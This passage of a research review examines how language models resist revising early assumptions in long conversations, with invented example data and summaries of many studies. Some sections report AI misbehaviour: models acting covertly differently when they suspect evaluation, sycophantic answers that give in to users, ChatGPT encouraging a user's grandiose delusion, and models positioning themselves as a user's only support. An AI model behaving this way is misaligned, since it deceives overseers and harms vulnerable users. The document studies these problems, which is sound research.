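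A preference for standing by earlier answers doesn't explain everything, however. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models arguments against their answers. All seven changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model's own earlier output than when the same argument was anonymous, by an average of 7.1 percentage points. Models seem to give extra weight to text they take to be their own, even when it argues against their current answer.

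A model doesn't always repeat a wrong answer because of the earlier conversation. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked small open models factual questions, then asked them to answer again, in some cases after telling them "Yes, that's correct." Neither approach fixed many wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 errors when simply asked again. Starting a new chat fixed none of them, so the earlier conversation can't have been what made them persist. When the user supplied the right answer, though, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases.

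Tran's comparison concerns whether a user's agreement fixes an error. To find out whether common ground has an effect beyond self-consistency, researchers would need to test whether agreement makes a later correction less effective. In the shop example, the model could write "The prices are probably too high" at turn 2 every time. Only the start of the owner's reply would change, and the rest of the conversation, including the news about the checkout, would be identical.

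| Start of the owner's reply | Prediction if only self-consistency matters | Prediction if acceptance adds something |
|---|---|---|
| "I've no idea either, but let's agree it's the prices." | Same resistance in all three versions | Most resistance |
| "So you think it's the prices." | Same resistance in all three versions | Less resistance |
| No comment on the diagnosis | Same resistance in all three versions | Less resistance |

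In the first version, the owner accepts the diagnosis but makes clear that this acceptance isn't evidence for it. In the second, the diagnosis is repeated but not accepted, to test whether repetition alone has an effect. Suppose the model dropped the diagnosis in 45 of 100 runs of the first version and in 60 of 100 runs of each of the other two. Mutual acceptance would then account for the 15-run difference. If the model dropped it in about 60 of 100 runs of all three versions, common ground wouldn't be needed to explain the results.

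Self-consistency also doesn't easily explain why resistance would keep growing. In *AMEL*, five turns of one-sided verdicts shifted the next verdict as much as fifty did. If frames work the same way, the shop model would resist revision about as much at turn 10 as at turn 25. But the result may not apply to a diagnosis that later work depends on, because the verdicts in *AMEL* were separate from one another.

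### Whether training rewards continuity

Models may give weight to their earlier replies because they learn to predict text. An author who says on page one that high prices are to blame seldom denies it on page two without explaining why, so a model that uses earlier statements will predict later ones better. Earlier statements also influence later ones in models trained only to predict text, which fits this explanation.

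Later training could strengthen the tendency, but this is conjecture. The conversations used in instruction training may contain few cases where the assistant withdraws something it said ten turns earlier. In preference training, raters may prefer a reply that continues smoothly to one that begins "I was wrong about the prices". But ratings could also weaken the tendency, since people tend to like a model that accepts their corrections.

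Armstrong compared three models before and after instruction training, and the results don't support a simple version of the conjecture.

| Model | Pairs in which a first Yes made a second Yes more likely | Average change in the probability of a second Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% before, 44% after | 9 points before, 9 after |
| Qwen3-4B | 74% before, 52% after | 7 points before, 17 after |
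| Mistral-7B | 93% before, 48% after | 15 points before, 9 after |

After instruction training, a Yes answer was less likely to lead to another Yes in all three models. The average size of the effect rose in one model, fell in another and stayed the same in the third. Training may have taught the models to distinguish better between questions, so that calling chess a sport counts against calling it a hobby. But some of the new negative effects may make no sense.

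Li and colleagues cite several attempts to train models to carry less over from earlier turns. If such training works, it shows that training can weaken the effect, but not what caused it. A more direct test would train two copies of a model on ratings that differ in only one respect. The first copy's ratings would favour replies that openly withdraw an earlier claim when the evidence calls for it, and the second's would favour replies that keep the claim anyway. If the second copy then kept the pricing diagnosis more often than the first after the same news about the checkout, that would be evidence that ratings can teach a model to hold on to a frame.

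## How to measure whether an assumption can still be revised

A researcher can test whether the shop model can still revise its price diagnosis by ending four different conversations with the same message from the owner: "The checkout page has been failing for half of all visitors since the month sales began to fall. What is the most likely cause of the drop?" The message is strong evidence that the checkout caused the drop, because both problems began in the same month.

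### Four versions of the shop conversation

The researcher runs each version 100 times and counts the replies that name the checkout fault as the main cause. The counts in this table are invented.

| Version | What the model reads before the news | Replies that name the checkout fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Nothing | 90 of 100 |
| Neutral | 24 turns about something else, such as the returns policy | 88 of 100 |
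| Single message | Every fact so far, and the owner's suspicion about prices, stated once | 80 of 100 |
| Shared dialogue | The original 24 turns, most of which assume that prices are the cause | 40 of 100 |

Adding the facts lowers the count from 90 to 80, which is reasonable because some of them support the price diagnosis. The further fall from 80 to 40, with the same facts, is lock-in. The neutral conversation, which tests the effect of length alone, lowers the count from 90 to 88. If length has the same effect in the shared dialogue, it explains about 2 of the 40 points.

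Chance also affects the counts. The standard error of the 40-point difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 100) ≈ 0.063

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from about 28 to 52 points. The 95% interval for the effect of length is about −7 to 11 points, so 100 runs are too few to show whether length matters.

These intervals cover only the variation between runs of one conversation about one shop. To say anything about models in general, the researcher would need to test many different problems and treat each problem, not each run, as a separate piece of evidence. Similarly, in its study of questions about videos, *The Cost of Conversation* calculates its intervals by resampling whole videos, because two questions about the same video aren't independent.

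The test compares each model with itself, so differences in general ability between models don't affect the result. *TurnWise* (2026) judges reply quality in the same way, comparing a model's reply in a conversation with its reply to an equivalent single prompt. If the conversational reply wins less than half the time, the conversation has made the model's replies worse.

The four versions leave out one possible cause, which is that the facts in the shared dialogue arrive a few at a time. This can lower a model's accuracy even if nobody suggests a wrong diagnosis. *The Cost of Conversation* gave 18 models clues about a video. When the clues came as a list in one message, the models kept 97.0% of the accuracy they had when the clues came in a paragraph, but they kept only 75.2% when the same clues came one per turn.

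A fifth version could measure this effect by spreading the shop's facts over 24 turns without anyone proposing a cause. If the model then named the checkout fault in 65 of 100 runs, scattering the facts would account for 15 of the 40 points and the shared diagnosis for only 25.

### Testing at several points

The hypothesis is that resistance grows, so the researcher has to repeat the test at several points in the conversation. The single message has to change each time, because it should contain only the facts that have come up so far. These counts are also invented.

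| Turn at which the news arrives | Single message | Shared dialogue | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 86 | 74 | 12 |
| 15 | 83 | 58 | 25 |
| 25 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

A rising gap like this one would support the hypothesis. If the gaps were 38, 41 and 40, the assumption would already be hard to revise at turn 5, and the next twenty turns would not have made it harder. With 100 runs per cell, the 28-point rise in the table has an interval of about 11 to 45 points. A rise of only 10 points could easily be due to chance.

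A longer conversation usually also contains more turns that rely on the assumption, so comparing results by turn number mixes the effect of length with the effect of that reliance. To separate them, the researcher could keep every conversation at 24 turns and vary how many turns rely on the price diagnosis, filling the rest with talk about returns.

### Adding weak evidence

A model that dropped every assumption at the first objection would do very well on the test described so far. The researcher therefore also needs a version in which the model should keep its diagnosis. In that version, the owner might write that one customer finds the checkout page old-fashioned, or that the office printer has broken. Here are invented results for three models that each worked on the price diagnosis for 24 turns.

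| Model | Drops the diagnosis after strong evidence | Drops it after weak evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 5% | 35 points |
| B | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| C | 85% | 10% | 75 points |

Model B looks best if the test uses only strong evidence, but it revises almost as often for bad reasons as for good ones. Model C has the best revisability. The researcher should report both rates and the difference between them, because a model with rates of 95% and 60% would also score 35 points, even though its problem would be the opposite of model A's.

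The closest existing experiment, in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has a similar safeguard. It adapts 414 tasks in maths, coding, database queries and software tool use. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, and the user later gives the weight and price needed to calculate the total cost, $300. In some versions, the user suggests changing the number of bags to 2, then either accepts the change, which makes the right answer $150, or says "Ignore that revision." A neutral version instead adds two questions about why the number of bags matters.

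Eight models solved 91.7% of the tasks when given everything in one message and 55.4% when given it over several turns. Accuracy was 51.0% with neutral questions, 49.9% after an accepted change and 47.4% after a rejected one. The models solved 90.9% of the changed tasks when a single message stated the new version directly, so the changes themselves did not make the tasks much harder.

The models did slightly worse when they should have kept a requirement than when they should have replaced it. Chen and colleagues also looked at tasks that a model had solved until the user suggested a change. After a rejection, 60% of the new wrong replies contained the rejected value, and after an acceptance, 31% contained the old one. Their check counted any mention, even in an explanation, so these figures don't prove that the model used the value. But the models often seemed to lose track of which of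 two values was in force, rather than simply sticking with the old one.

Four of the models were also tested with up to four rounds of questions or rejected suggestions. Accuracy was 8.1 points lower after four rounds of questions and 20.8 points lower after four rejected suggestions. The neutral conversation in the shop test may therefore lower accuracy by itself, particularly if it touches on the same problem. But these users were giving instructions, and a model can follow a new instruction without weighing evidence or admitting that its diagnosis was wrong.

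### Beliefs, actions and leftovers

Counting which cause a reply names is simple, but it treats a hesitant answer and a confident one alike. Some researchers ask for a rating instead. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* has models rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 and defines the shift as

shift = s × (later rating − earlier rating)

where s is −1 if the earlier rating was above 50 and +1 if it was below. A positive shift is a move away from the model's original side. If the shop model's agreement that prices are the main cause falls from 80 to 50, the shift is −1 × (50 − 80) = 30. The formula doesn't say whether 30 was enough. If the news justified a fall to 20, the model moved only half as far as it should have.

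Asking for the earlier rating can also change the later one, just as seeing its first answer affected Gemma in the latitude test. The researcher should therefore get the two ratings from separate copies of the conversation.

A model may also say one thing and do another. The same paper measures behaviour by recording which of several software tools a model chooses, and it found that belief and behaviour sometimes shifted by different amounts. The shop model could have one tool for changing prices and another for reporting a fault. But a sensible adviser would report a broken checkout even if high prices were the main problem, so that choice alone is weak evidence of the model's diagnosis. A better test would let the model fund only one project.

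A model's work may still reflect an old assumption after the model has revised it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who need to know why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the upbeat tone it had chosen for the board.

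Lin and colleagues call such traces old-hypothesis contamination. They suggest one way to score it, where each support score measures how well the reply fits an interpretation:

contamination = max(0, support for the old interpretation − support for the new one)

This formula can miss traces of the old interpretation. If a memo scores 0.4 for the board meeting and 0.8 for the engineers, contamination is 0, even though the memo still has some of the wrong tone. The researchers had a model look for these traces, and they also compared how often replies acknowledged a correction with how often they acted on it. On coding tasks, the models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and revised their work in 86.4% of cases. On writing tasks, they acknowledged 84.0% and revised their work in 94.3% of cases, so a model can act on a correction without acknowledging it.

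*AFVE-Bench* (2026) examines a related fault, in which a reply adopts the new frame but still describes the old one. It notes that most tests of revision check only whether the reply meets the current request. The shop model could pass such a test with a good plan for repairing the checkout, even if the plan began by calling the repair part of the pricing strategy.

### Divergence from a reference

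Other measures use the probabilities that a model gives to its possible answers. Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two sets of probabilities. If q(y) is the tested model's probability for answer y and p(y) is the reference's, then

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

where the sum covers all possible answers. Suppose the shop model gives prices 70% and the checkout 30%, and the reference gives them 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7 / 0.2) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 / 0.8), or about 0.58. It would be 0 if the two agreed exactly.

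In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) calculate this divergence at every turn by comparing the tokens a model might write next with those GPT-4.1 might write. They don't assume GPT-4.1 is always right, and they call the result a proxy for drift, not a measure of correctness. Two models that agree on the diagnosis can still diverge on this measure because one would write "checkout" and the other "payment page". The researchers also compare the meaning of the replies and have another model rate them.

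A more serious problem for measuring lock-in is that the reference model, GPT-4.1, reads the same conversation as the tested model. If 24 turns about pricing lead GPT-4.1 to name prices as the cause too, the divergence could be close to 0 while both models are wrong. A better reference would be the tested model's answers when it reads only the single message that contains all the facts. Those answers could still be wrong, but the shared dialogue couldn't have influenced them.

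### The residual gap and conditional contamination

Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measures what remains of a wrong answer after a repair. In the experiments, a user pushes a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question three times, more firmly each time, and then takes it back or asks the model to ignore it. For a wrong answer w, the residual gap is

residual gap = P(w after the repair) − P(w in a clean conversation)

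In a clean conversation, nobody has argued for the wrong answer, w. If the shop model gives prices a probability of 0.15 in a clean conversation and 0.45 after the owner has withdrawn the suspicion, the gap is 0.30. We subtract the clean probability because some wrong answers are fairly likely even when nobody has argued for them.

The gap tracks only one wrong answer, so a model that moved from blaming prices to blaming the website's colours could have a gap of 0 and still be wrong. Shnaidman therefore counts a model as recovered only if its accuracy, its probability for the right answer and two measures of its certainty are also close to their clean values. The conversations contain both the user's claims and the model's own replies, so the gap can't show which of them caused the persistence. To check whether length alone explained the gap, Shnaidman used equally long neutral conversations,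 which left almost no gap on average.

Shnaidman also counts the questions that the conversation spoiled:

conditional contamination = questions right when clean but wrong after the repair / questions right when clean

If a model answers 300 of 500 questions correctly in clean conversations and gets 60 of those 300 wrong after the repair, its conditional contamination is 60 / 300, or 20%. The measure excludes questions the model got wrong in clean conversations, including any that the conversation helped it get right. It also doesn't capture changes in confidence that leave the top answer the same, such as a fall from 95% to 55%.

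Shnaidman takes the most probable option as the model's answer, so the result doesn't vary from run to run. Ordinary chat replies would vary, and some right answers would turn wrong by chance. A researcher could estimate how many by running the clean conversations twice.

All of Shnaidman's questions have known answers. The Martingale Score from He and colleagues doesn't need them. It fits a straight line across many questions:

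change in belief = β₁ × starting belief + β₀ + error

The score is the slope β₁. At a slope of 0.2, beliefs that start at 80% rise by 6 points more, on average, than beliefs that start at 50% (0.2 × 30 = 6). An ideal reasoner would have a slope of 0, since it couldn't know in advance which way new evidence would move its beliefs.

That reasoning fails in the shop test because the researcher always supplies evidence against the model's diagnosis, so even an ideal reasoner's confidence in the diagnosis would predictably fall. The score suits cases where the evidence doesn't depend on what the model already believes, such as forecasts that a model updates as it reads the news.

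### Reading and judging the answers

Calculating the residual gap and the divergence requires token probabilities. Anyone can read these from an open-weight model, and all seven of Shnaidman's models are open-weight, but some companies don't reveal them for their models. In that case, a researcher can run each conversation many times and count the answers. This works for large effects, but Shnaidman's strict standard for recovery allows an average gap of at most 0.025. Measuring the gap on one question that precisely would take around 1,100 runs of each conversation when the wrong answer has a probability of about 10%.

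Probabilities and self-reported confidence may also be poor guides to how strongly a model holds a view. He and colleagues therefore had a judge model read the first model's reasoning and estimate the belief it expressed, and checked that different judges gave consistent results. But a judge that reads the whole shop conversation may come to share its assumptions.

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested this kind of influence by having six models rate identical answers with and without a discussion in which six people had given their views on the question. The discussion raised some models' ratings and lowered others', so an average over all the models could hide the effect. The models were also unreliable when they weren't given the right answer. They rated correct answers highly 73.3% of the time without it, compared with 97.5% when they had it.

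A judge can be misled even when it can check the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges assessed the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had first read a false assessment from a supposed expert scored the transfer 0.70 and failed it, while the other scored it 0.99.

In the shop test, the judge should see only the final reply and answer a narrow question, such as which cause the reply names as most likely. In *The Cost of Conversation*, for example, the judge, GPT-4.1, only picks out the answer from each reply, and fixed rules then decide whether it is right. A manual check of 100 replies agreed with the resulting scores 99% of the time. It also helps if the judge is a different model from the one being tested. Lin and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge replies that included its own, and they call for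 further tests with human judges.

### Who writes the earlier turns

A test with hundreds of long conversations usually needs a script or a model to play the user. Chen and colleagues used a Qwen model and told it to be brief and reveal at most one piece of the task at a time. They inspected 2,345 of its messages, and 98.6% of those meant to pass on part of the task did so correctly. The model delivered the facts, but a real shop owner might also argue, change the subject or doubt the diagnosis.

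*Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) describes two ways to check how realistic simulated customers are. In the first, the simulator rewrites one customer message at a time in real conversations. Researchers can compare each rewrite directly with what the person wrote, but they can't see how a whole conversation would develop. In the second, the simulator holds entire conversations with a simulated assistant. Strange behaviour is easier to notice this way, but the assistant may be causing it.

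Fixed messages make the four versions easier to compare, because a simulated owner might word the news differently each time. They can also make the conversation odd. For example, the model might ask when sales began to fall, and the next scripted message might be a list of profit margins. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), which uses the same eight-turn sequence for every task, acknowledges that such a script can't represent all natural conversations.

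A third option is prefilling, where the researcher takes a real conversation and has the model continue it from turn 25. The owner's messages are natural, but another model may have written the replies. Gemma defended an answer less when it was attributed to another model, and the tested model might likewise defend a diagnosis less if the replies don't read like its own. A researcher could test this by having each model hold the conversation itself and then swapping the transcripts between models.

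Real conversations also have to be selected carefully, because picking only those in which the first model got stuck will make lock-in look more common than it is. Someone also has to write the matching single message and include every fact that supports the price diagnosis.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may change the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites cases in which models wrote that they seemed to be in an evaluation. It also cites work in which OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research changed how much models reasoned about being evaluated. The models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed this reasoning, and less often when they introduced it.

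In the shop test, a model might notice that the checkout news contradicts a tidy conversation and guess that it is being tested on whether it will reconsider. It might then be more careful than usual, so the test would underestimate lock-in.

The error could also go the other way. A single message that lists a dozen facts and ends with a question looks more like a test than a 24-turn chat does. If the model is more careful with the single message for that reason, some of the 40-point gap will come from that extra care. To check, the researcher could stop each version just before the final reply and ask a separate copy of the model how likely it is that the conversation is a test. If the answers differ much between versions, the gap doesn't measure lock-in alone. The evidence from OpenAI and Apollo concerns covert behaviour, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be here.

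### What existing benchmarks score

Few well-known benchmarks test any part of this. For *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders scored 16 benchmarks 0, 1 or 2 on how they cover each of eight aspects of a conversation, including grounding. A benchmark got a 2 for grounding if it explicitly tested whether a model establishes, maintains or repairs common ground, and a 1 if the model only had to use information from earlier turns.

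| Score for grounding | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 2 | Rifts, Common Ground |
| 1 | MT-Bench, Chatbot Arena, CURATe, τ-bench |
| 0 | TruthfulQA, IFEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench, JudgeBench, HELM, RewardBench, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, SafetyBench |

In the Common Ground puzzle benchmark, people working with GPT-4.1 had to repeat a correction. Rifts is built from real chat logs and tests whether a model asks for clarification or follows up when it should, but it scores only the next turn.

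The coders agreed on 120 of their 128 scores. Grounding was one of the harder aspects to judge, and they initially disagreed about it for CURATe and WildBench. Vishwarupe and colleagues chose benchmarks for their influence or relevance and didn't try to cover the whole field. Several of the zeros are unsurprising. MMLU-Pro, for example, consists of separate exam questions. WildBench is more informative because it scores only single replies, even though it draws on more than a million real chat logs and includes conversations of up to five turns.

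None of the 16 benchmarks scores whether a model helps the user check its answer, for instance by pointing out what it has assumed. A model that ended a discount plan for a shop with "this assumes that customers can complete a purchase" would get no credit for the warning. A benchmark can also score 2 for grounding without measuring whether an assumption can still be revised. Rifts stops after one reply. In Common Ground, people and models rebuild patterns, but they don't first agree on a false explanation that later evidence could overturn.

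## Whether resistance to revision grows with conversation length

Most studies of long conversations compare a whole conversation with a single message instead of testing the model at several points. They can show that having a conversation matters, but not that its effect grows with length.

### Tasks that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the best-known comparison of this kind. They tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 tasks such as writing code, querying databases and solving maths problems. In one problem, Jay wants 60 snowballs for a fight and makes 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The model received either the whole problem at once or one detail per turn from a simulated user, who first asked how long Jay would need to get ready.

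A model that responds before it receives the last detail, about the melting, might answer three hours. The right answer is five, so the model has to revise its answer when that detail arrives.

All 15 models scored lower when the tasks came in pieces, by 39% on average. GPT-4.1, for example, solved 93% of the database tasks from a single message and 46% from a conversation. When a single message listed all the pieces, the models kept about 95% of their normal scores, so rewording the tasks explains little of the drop.

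The models could still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that scores in the best runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. They report that models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on those guesses even after the user had supplied the facts.

A further test suggests that this apparent lock-in doesn't grow with conversation length. The researchers split 31 of the tasks into different numbers of pieces, from two to eight, and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with two pieces, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. If every extra turn made an early guess harder to give up, eight pieces should have reduced reliability more than two did.

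In another test, similar to the shop comparison, the simulated user ended some conversations by restating every detail in one message. GPT-4o then scored 76.6%, compared with 90.9% when it got the same list with no conversation before it. The final message contained everything the model needed, so the earlier turns must have lowered its score by about 14 points.

*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) suggests how this could happen. Models' final answers usually followed their previous replies closely, as rated by GPT-4o, and did so about equally whether those replies were right or wrong.

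A model's performance can also rise and then fall during a conversation. *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), a study of models that handle both text and images, found that 34% of first attempts at text questions were correct, compared with 51% of sixth attempts and 26% of tenth attempts. The paper interprets the later fall as a sign that a model still revising after six attempts is drifting away from the answer. But the questions that lead to a tenth attempt may be harder, which would also lower the score.

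### Whether the models misunderstood the user

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the drop to a misunderstanding between user and model. They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a model trained to be helpful, since users dislike endless questions. The simulated users in these tests never say that a guess is wrong. They give the next detail instead, and the model may treat that as approval.

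Liu and colleagues separate working out what the user wants from carrying it out:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might want. GPT-5.2 scored 48.5% when the instructions came in pieces, compared with 92.7% when they were complete (the paper's figure, though its four task scores average about 91%). If every misreading led to a wrong answer, this drop would mean the model understood the user correctly only about 52% of the time (0.485 / 0.927 ≈ 0.52).

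Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request. The main model then answers that request without seeing the conversation. Another model compares failed conversations with successful single messages and writes a short list of rules for the mediator. With the mediator, GPT-5.2's score rose to 72.6%.

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem. GPT-4o-mini scored 53.6% on the conversations, 54.7% with a summary and 56.5% with a system that stored and retrieved facts, but 73.9% with the mediator.

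The mediator clarified the request, but it also removed the model's earlier guesses, because one of its rules was to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. Its success therefore doesn't show that intent was the cause. If those guesses had kept the model from revising its answer, removing them would have helped just as much. GPT-4o's 14-point loss after a full restatement suggests that the old replies do some harm even when the request is clear.

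Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the information needed to understand the user is missing from the conversation. That may be true of many real requests, but in these tests the user eventually supplied every detail. They also seem to misread Laban and colleagues' results when they claim that models of all sizes lose about 60% of their performance. The models kept about 60% and lost about 40%.

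Still, the criticism matters for the hypothesis because a real person who saw "three hours" would probably object that some of the snowballs melt, and the model might then correct itself. Some newer models also lose less performance when a task comes in pieces, though Li and colleagues still found a gap in every model they tested.

### Beliefs that move during a conversation

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* reports that models' opinions changed substantially over ten rounds of debate, which suggests that longer conversations don't simply make models more stubborn. Pairs of models debated 30 safety questions and 30 moral dilemmas on which models often disagreed. The researchers compared each model's stated position and its actions before and after the ten rounds.

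| Model | Changed its stated position | Changed its action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

When the other model used a set persuasion technique, such as presenting relevant facts, GPT-5 changed its position in up to 72.7% of cases.

The researchers also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation went on. In the shop example, the model might similarly agree early on that the checkout was to blame but take longer to stop recommending discounts.

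These results show that arguments in a long conversation can change views a model got from training. In the shop, though, the view that has to change came from the conversation itself. A model might be easily persuaded of a view during a conversation and then be slow to give it up. Testing this would have required persuading a model of something over ten rounds and then presenting good evidence against it.

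Stated positions may have stopped moving early because the remaining ones had become harder to change, or because the later rounds repeated the same arguments.

Reading had a smaller effect than debate, and more text didn't always increase it. The models read up to 80,000 tokens of political writing. With conservative texts, their positions generally shifted further the more they read. With progressive texts, their positions usually shifted early or not at all, perhaps because the models already leaned progressive. Hiding the sentences most relevant to a question did not consistently reduce the shift, so the overall slant of a text may matter more than its specific arguments.

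*DERELAB* (2026) comes closer to testing revision, because new information in its conversations changes the correct answer. When the correct answer changed, GPT-5.1 kept its first answer in 43% of conversations and Qwen3-32B in 48%, while GPT-5-mini and Gemma-4-31B did so in 5% or fewer. These figures don't show whether any of the models would have kept its first answer less often in a shorter conversation.

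### Effects that level off

Dongre and colleagues looked at whether models drift further from their instructions with every turn. In one task, a model had to write three bullet points in a formal academic tone while the user increasingly asked for a chattier style. In another, models played customers who wanted to buy something or change a flight. Over eight to ten turns, the divergence between the tested models' token probabilities and GPT-4.1's fluctuated around a stable level and didn't keep growing.

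To estimate that level, they fitted a line to the change from each turn to the next:

change in divergence = a + b × current divergence

The change is zero when the divergence equals −a / b. With a = 10 and b = −0.5, for example, the stable level is 20. A negative b means high values tend to fall, which the researchers interpret as a force pulling the model back. But random variation around a fixed level also gives a negative b, because an unusually high value is normally followed by a lower one. The flat curves are therefore better evidence than the slope.

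Reminding the models of the goal lowered the stable level, from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The drift sometimes resumed later.

A stable level of divergence doesn't rule out lock-in, since a model can be consistently wrong. The effect of a reminder would also depend on its content. "Remember that we want to raise sales" might help the model find the checkout fault, while "Remember that we're fixing the prices" would probably make the fault harder to find.

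Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, found that a model can get stuck in one way of relating to a user, which he calls lock-in. His scale runs from encouraging the user to turn to friends, family or professionals to presenting the model as the user's only support. Chen used instructions and conversation to push small open models towards one end or the other, then replaced the instructions with generic ones and continued with identical neutral messages. The two sets of conversations stayed about 60 points apart on a 100-point scale.

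The effect seemed to depend on the conversation history. When Chen deleted the turns that had pushed the model in a new direction, the model returned to its earlier stance, but when he left them in, it hardly moved back. Shuffling the turns that had established the stance made little difference. A single statement, by contrast, lost about 80% of its effect with each turn.

Chen tested conversations of up to 36 turns, and the effect stopped growing after about six. So earlier turns can have a lasting influence that doesn't get stronger. He calls the effect length-dependent because short conversations didn't produce it. But his short and long tests also differed in content, so the number of turns that expressed the stance may explain the difference.

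Chen's lock-in is not quite framing lock-in, because the neutral messages gave the models no reason to change, and the models did respond when later turns pushed them another way. People agreed on the scores only at the two ends of the scale, so the results can't show smaller changes in between.

Other effects of a conversation fade. In *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), simulated users shared increasingly personal matters and then went back to small talk. After four turns of small talk, 30 of 38 measurable effects on the models' behaviour were still detectable, but the median effect had shrunk to 58% of its original size. If the rate was steady, it shrank by about 13% per turn.

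*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) tracked a model's internal states during a conversation about chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some spiritual traditions). The states changed considerably, but the change was partly reversed by one exchange at the end in which the model criticized its earlier replies. This is evidence against resistance to revision growing steadily with conversation length, though the model may only have been taking on the role of a critic.

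### Continuing a conversation that has gone wrong

In December 2025, Anthropic published tests of whether its Claude models could correct course in real conversations that users had shared as feedback. It prefilled newer models with part of each conversation, in which older Claude models had written the replies. Anthropic compared this to steering a ship that is already moving, because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said.

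In the test of sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. These figures are hard to interpret because Anthropic used a broad set of older conversations and didn't select those with bad replies. If half needed no correction, for instance, the best possible score would be 50%, and Haiku's 37% would be about three quarters of that.

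The models did much better on conversations about suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Single messages with a clear risk | Test conversations of several turns | Older conversations to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |

The numbers are shares of appropriate responses. All three models scored lower in conversations than on single messages, but the conversations involved different and often more ambiguous situations, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of length. Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher when continuing an older model's conversation than in the ordinary conversation test.

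Opus 4.5 was the best of the tested models at correcting course on self-harm and the worst on sycophancy, so its willingness to break with an earlier conversation seems to depend heavily on the subject. Anthropic says Haiku did better on sycophancy because its training emphasized pushing back, which users sometimes found excessive, and that it reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5. If that is right, training can change how readily a model breaks with an earlier conversation, even when the conversation's length stays the same.

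### What real conversations show

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an automatic classifier on about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026. It found sycophancy in 9% of them overall and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they didn't.

Pushback gives a model a chance to revise, so these figures suggest that Claude sometimes gave in too easily rather than holding on to its earlier view. But giving in can also strengthen the user's framing, for example if someone insists that their partner is manipulative and Claude drops its doubts. Conversations with pushback may also be longer or more heated, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pushback.

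Anthropic then had newer models continue conversations in which older ones had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdict when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but it drew on the earlier turns to go beyond the question, pointing out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

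Anthropic's newer system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, compare one model with another. The July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 describes its behaviour over several turns as in line with Opus 4.8. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 says it did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. Neither comparison isolates the effect of conversation length, because two models can do equally well overall even if both get worse as conversations go on.

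Public chat logs contain few long conversations. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), nearly 60% of conversations in WildChat and over 90% in LMSYS-Chat-1M have fewer than 1,000 tokens. A typical shop conversation would have more than that by turn 25.

The long conversations that researchers have examined closely tend to be ones that went badly. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user who came to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. ChatGPT encouraged this belief for nearly a month. The case shows that a false frame can last through a long conversation, but there was no shorter conversation to compare it with.

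Chen describes a study by Moore and colleagues of chat logs from 19 users who were harmed by their conversations. In those logs, conversations tended to last longer when the relationship between user and model became more intense. The frame may make the conversation longer, since people may keep talking to a model that makes them feel special. In that case, the longest conversations in a log study could have the firmest frames even if length did not make them firmer.

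### Length or frame-bearing turns

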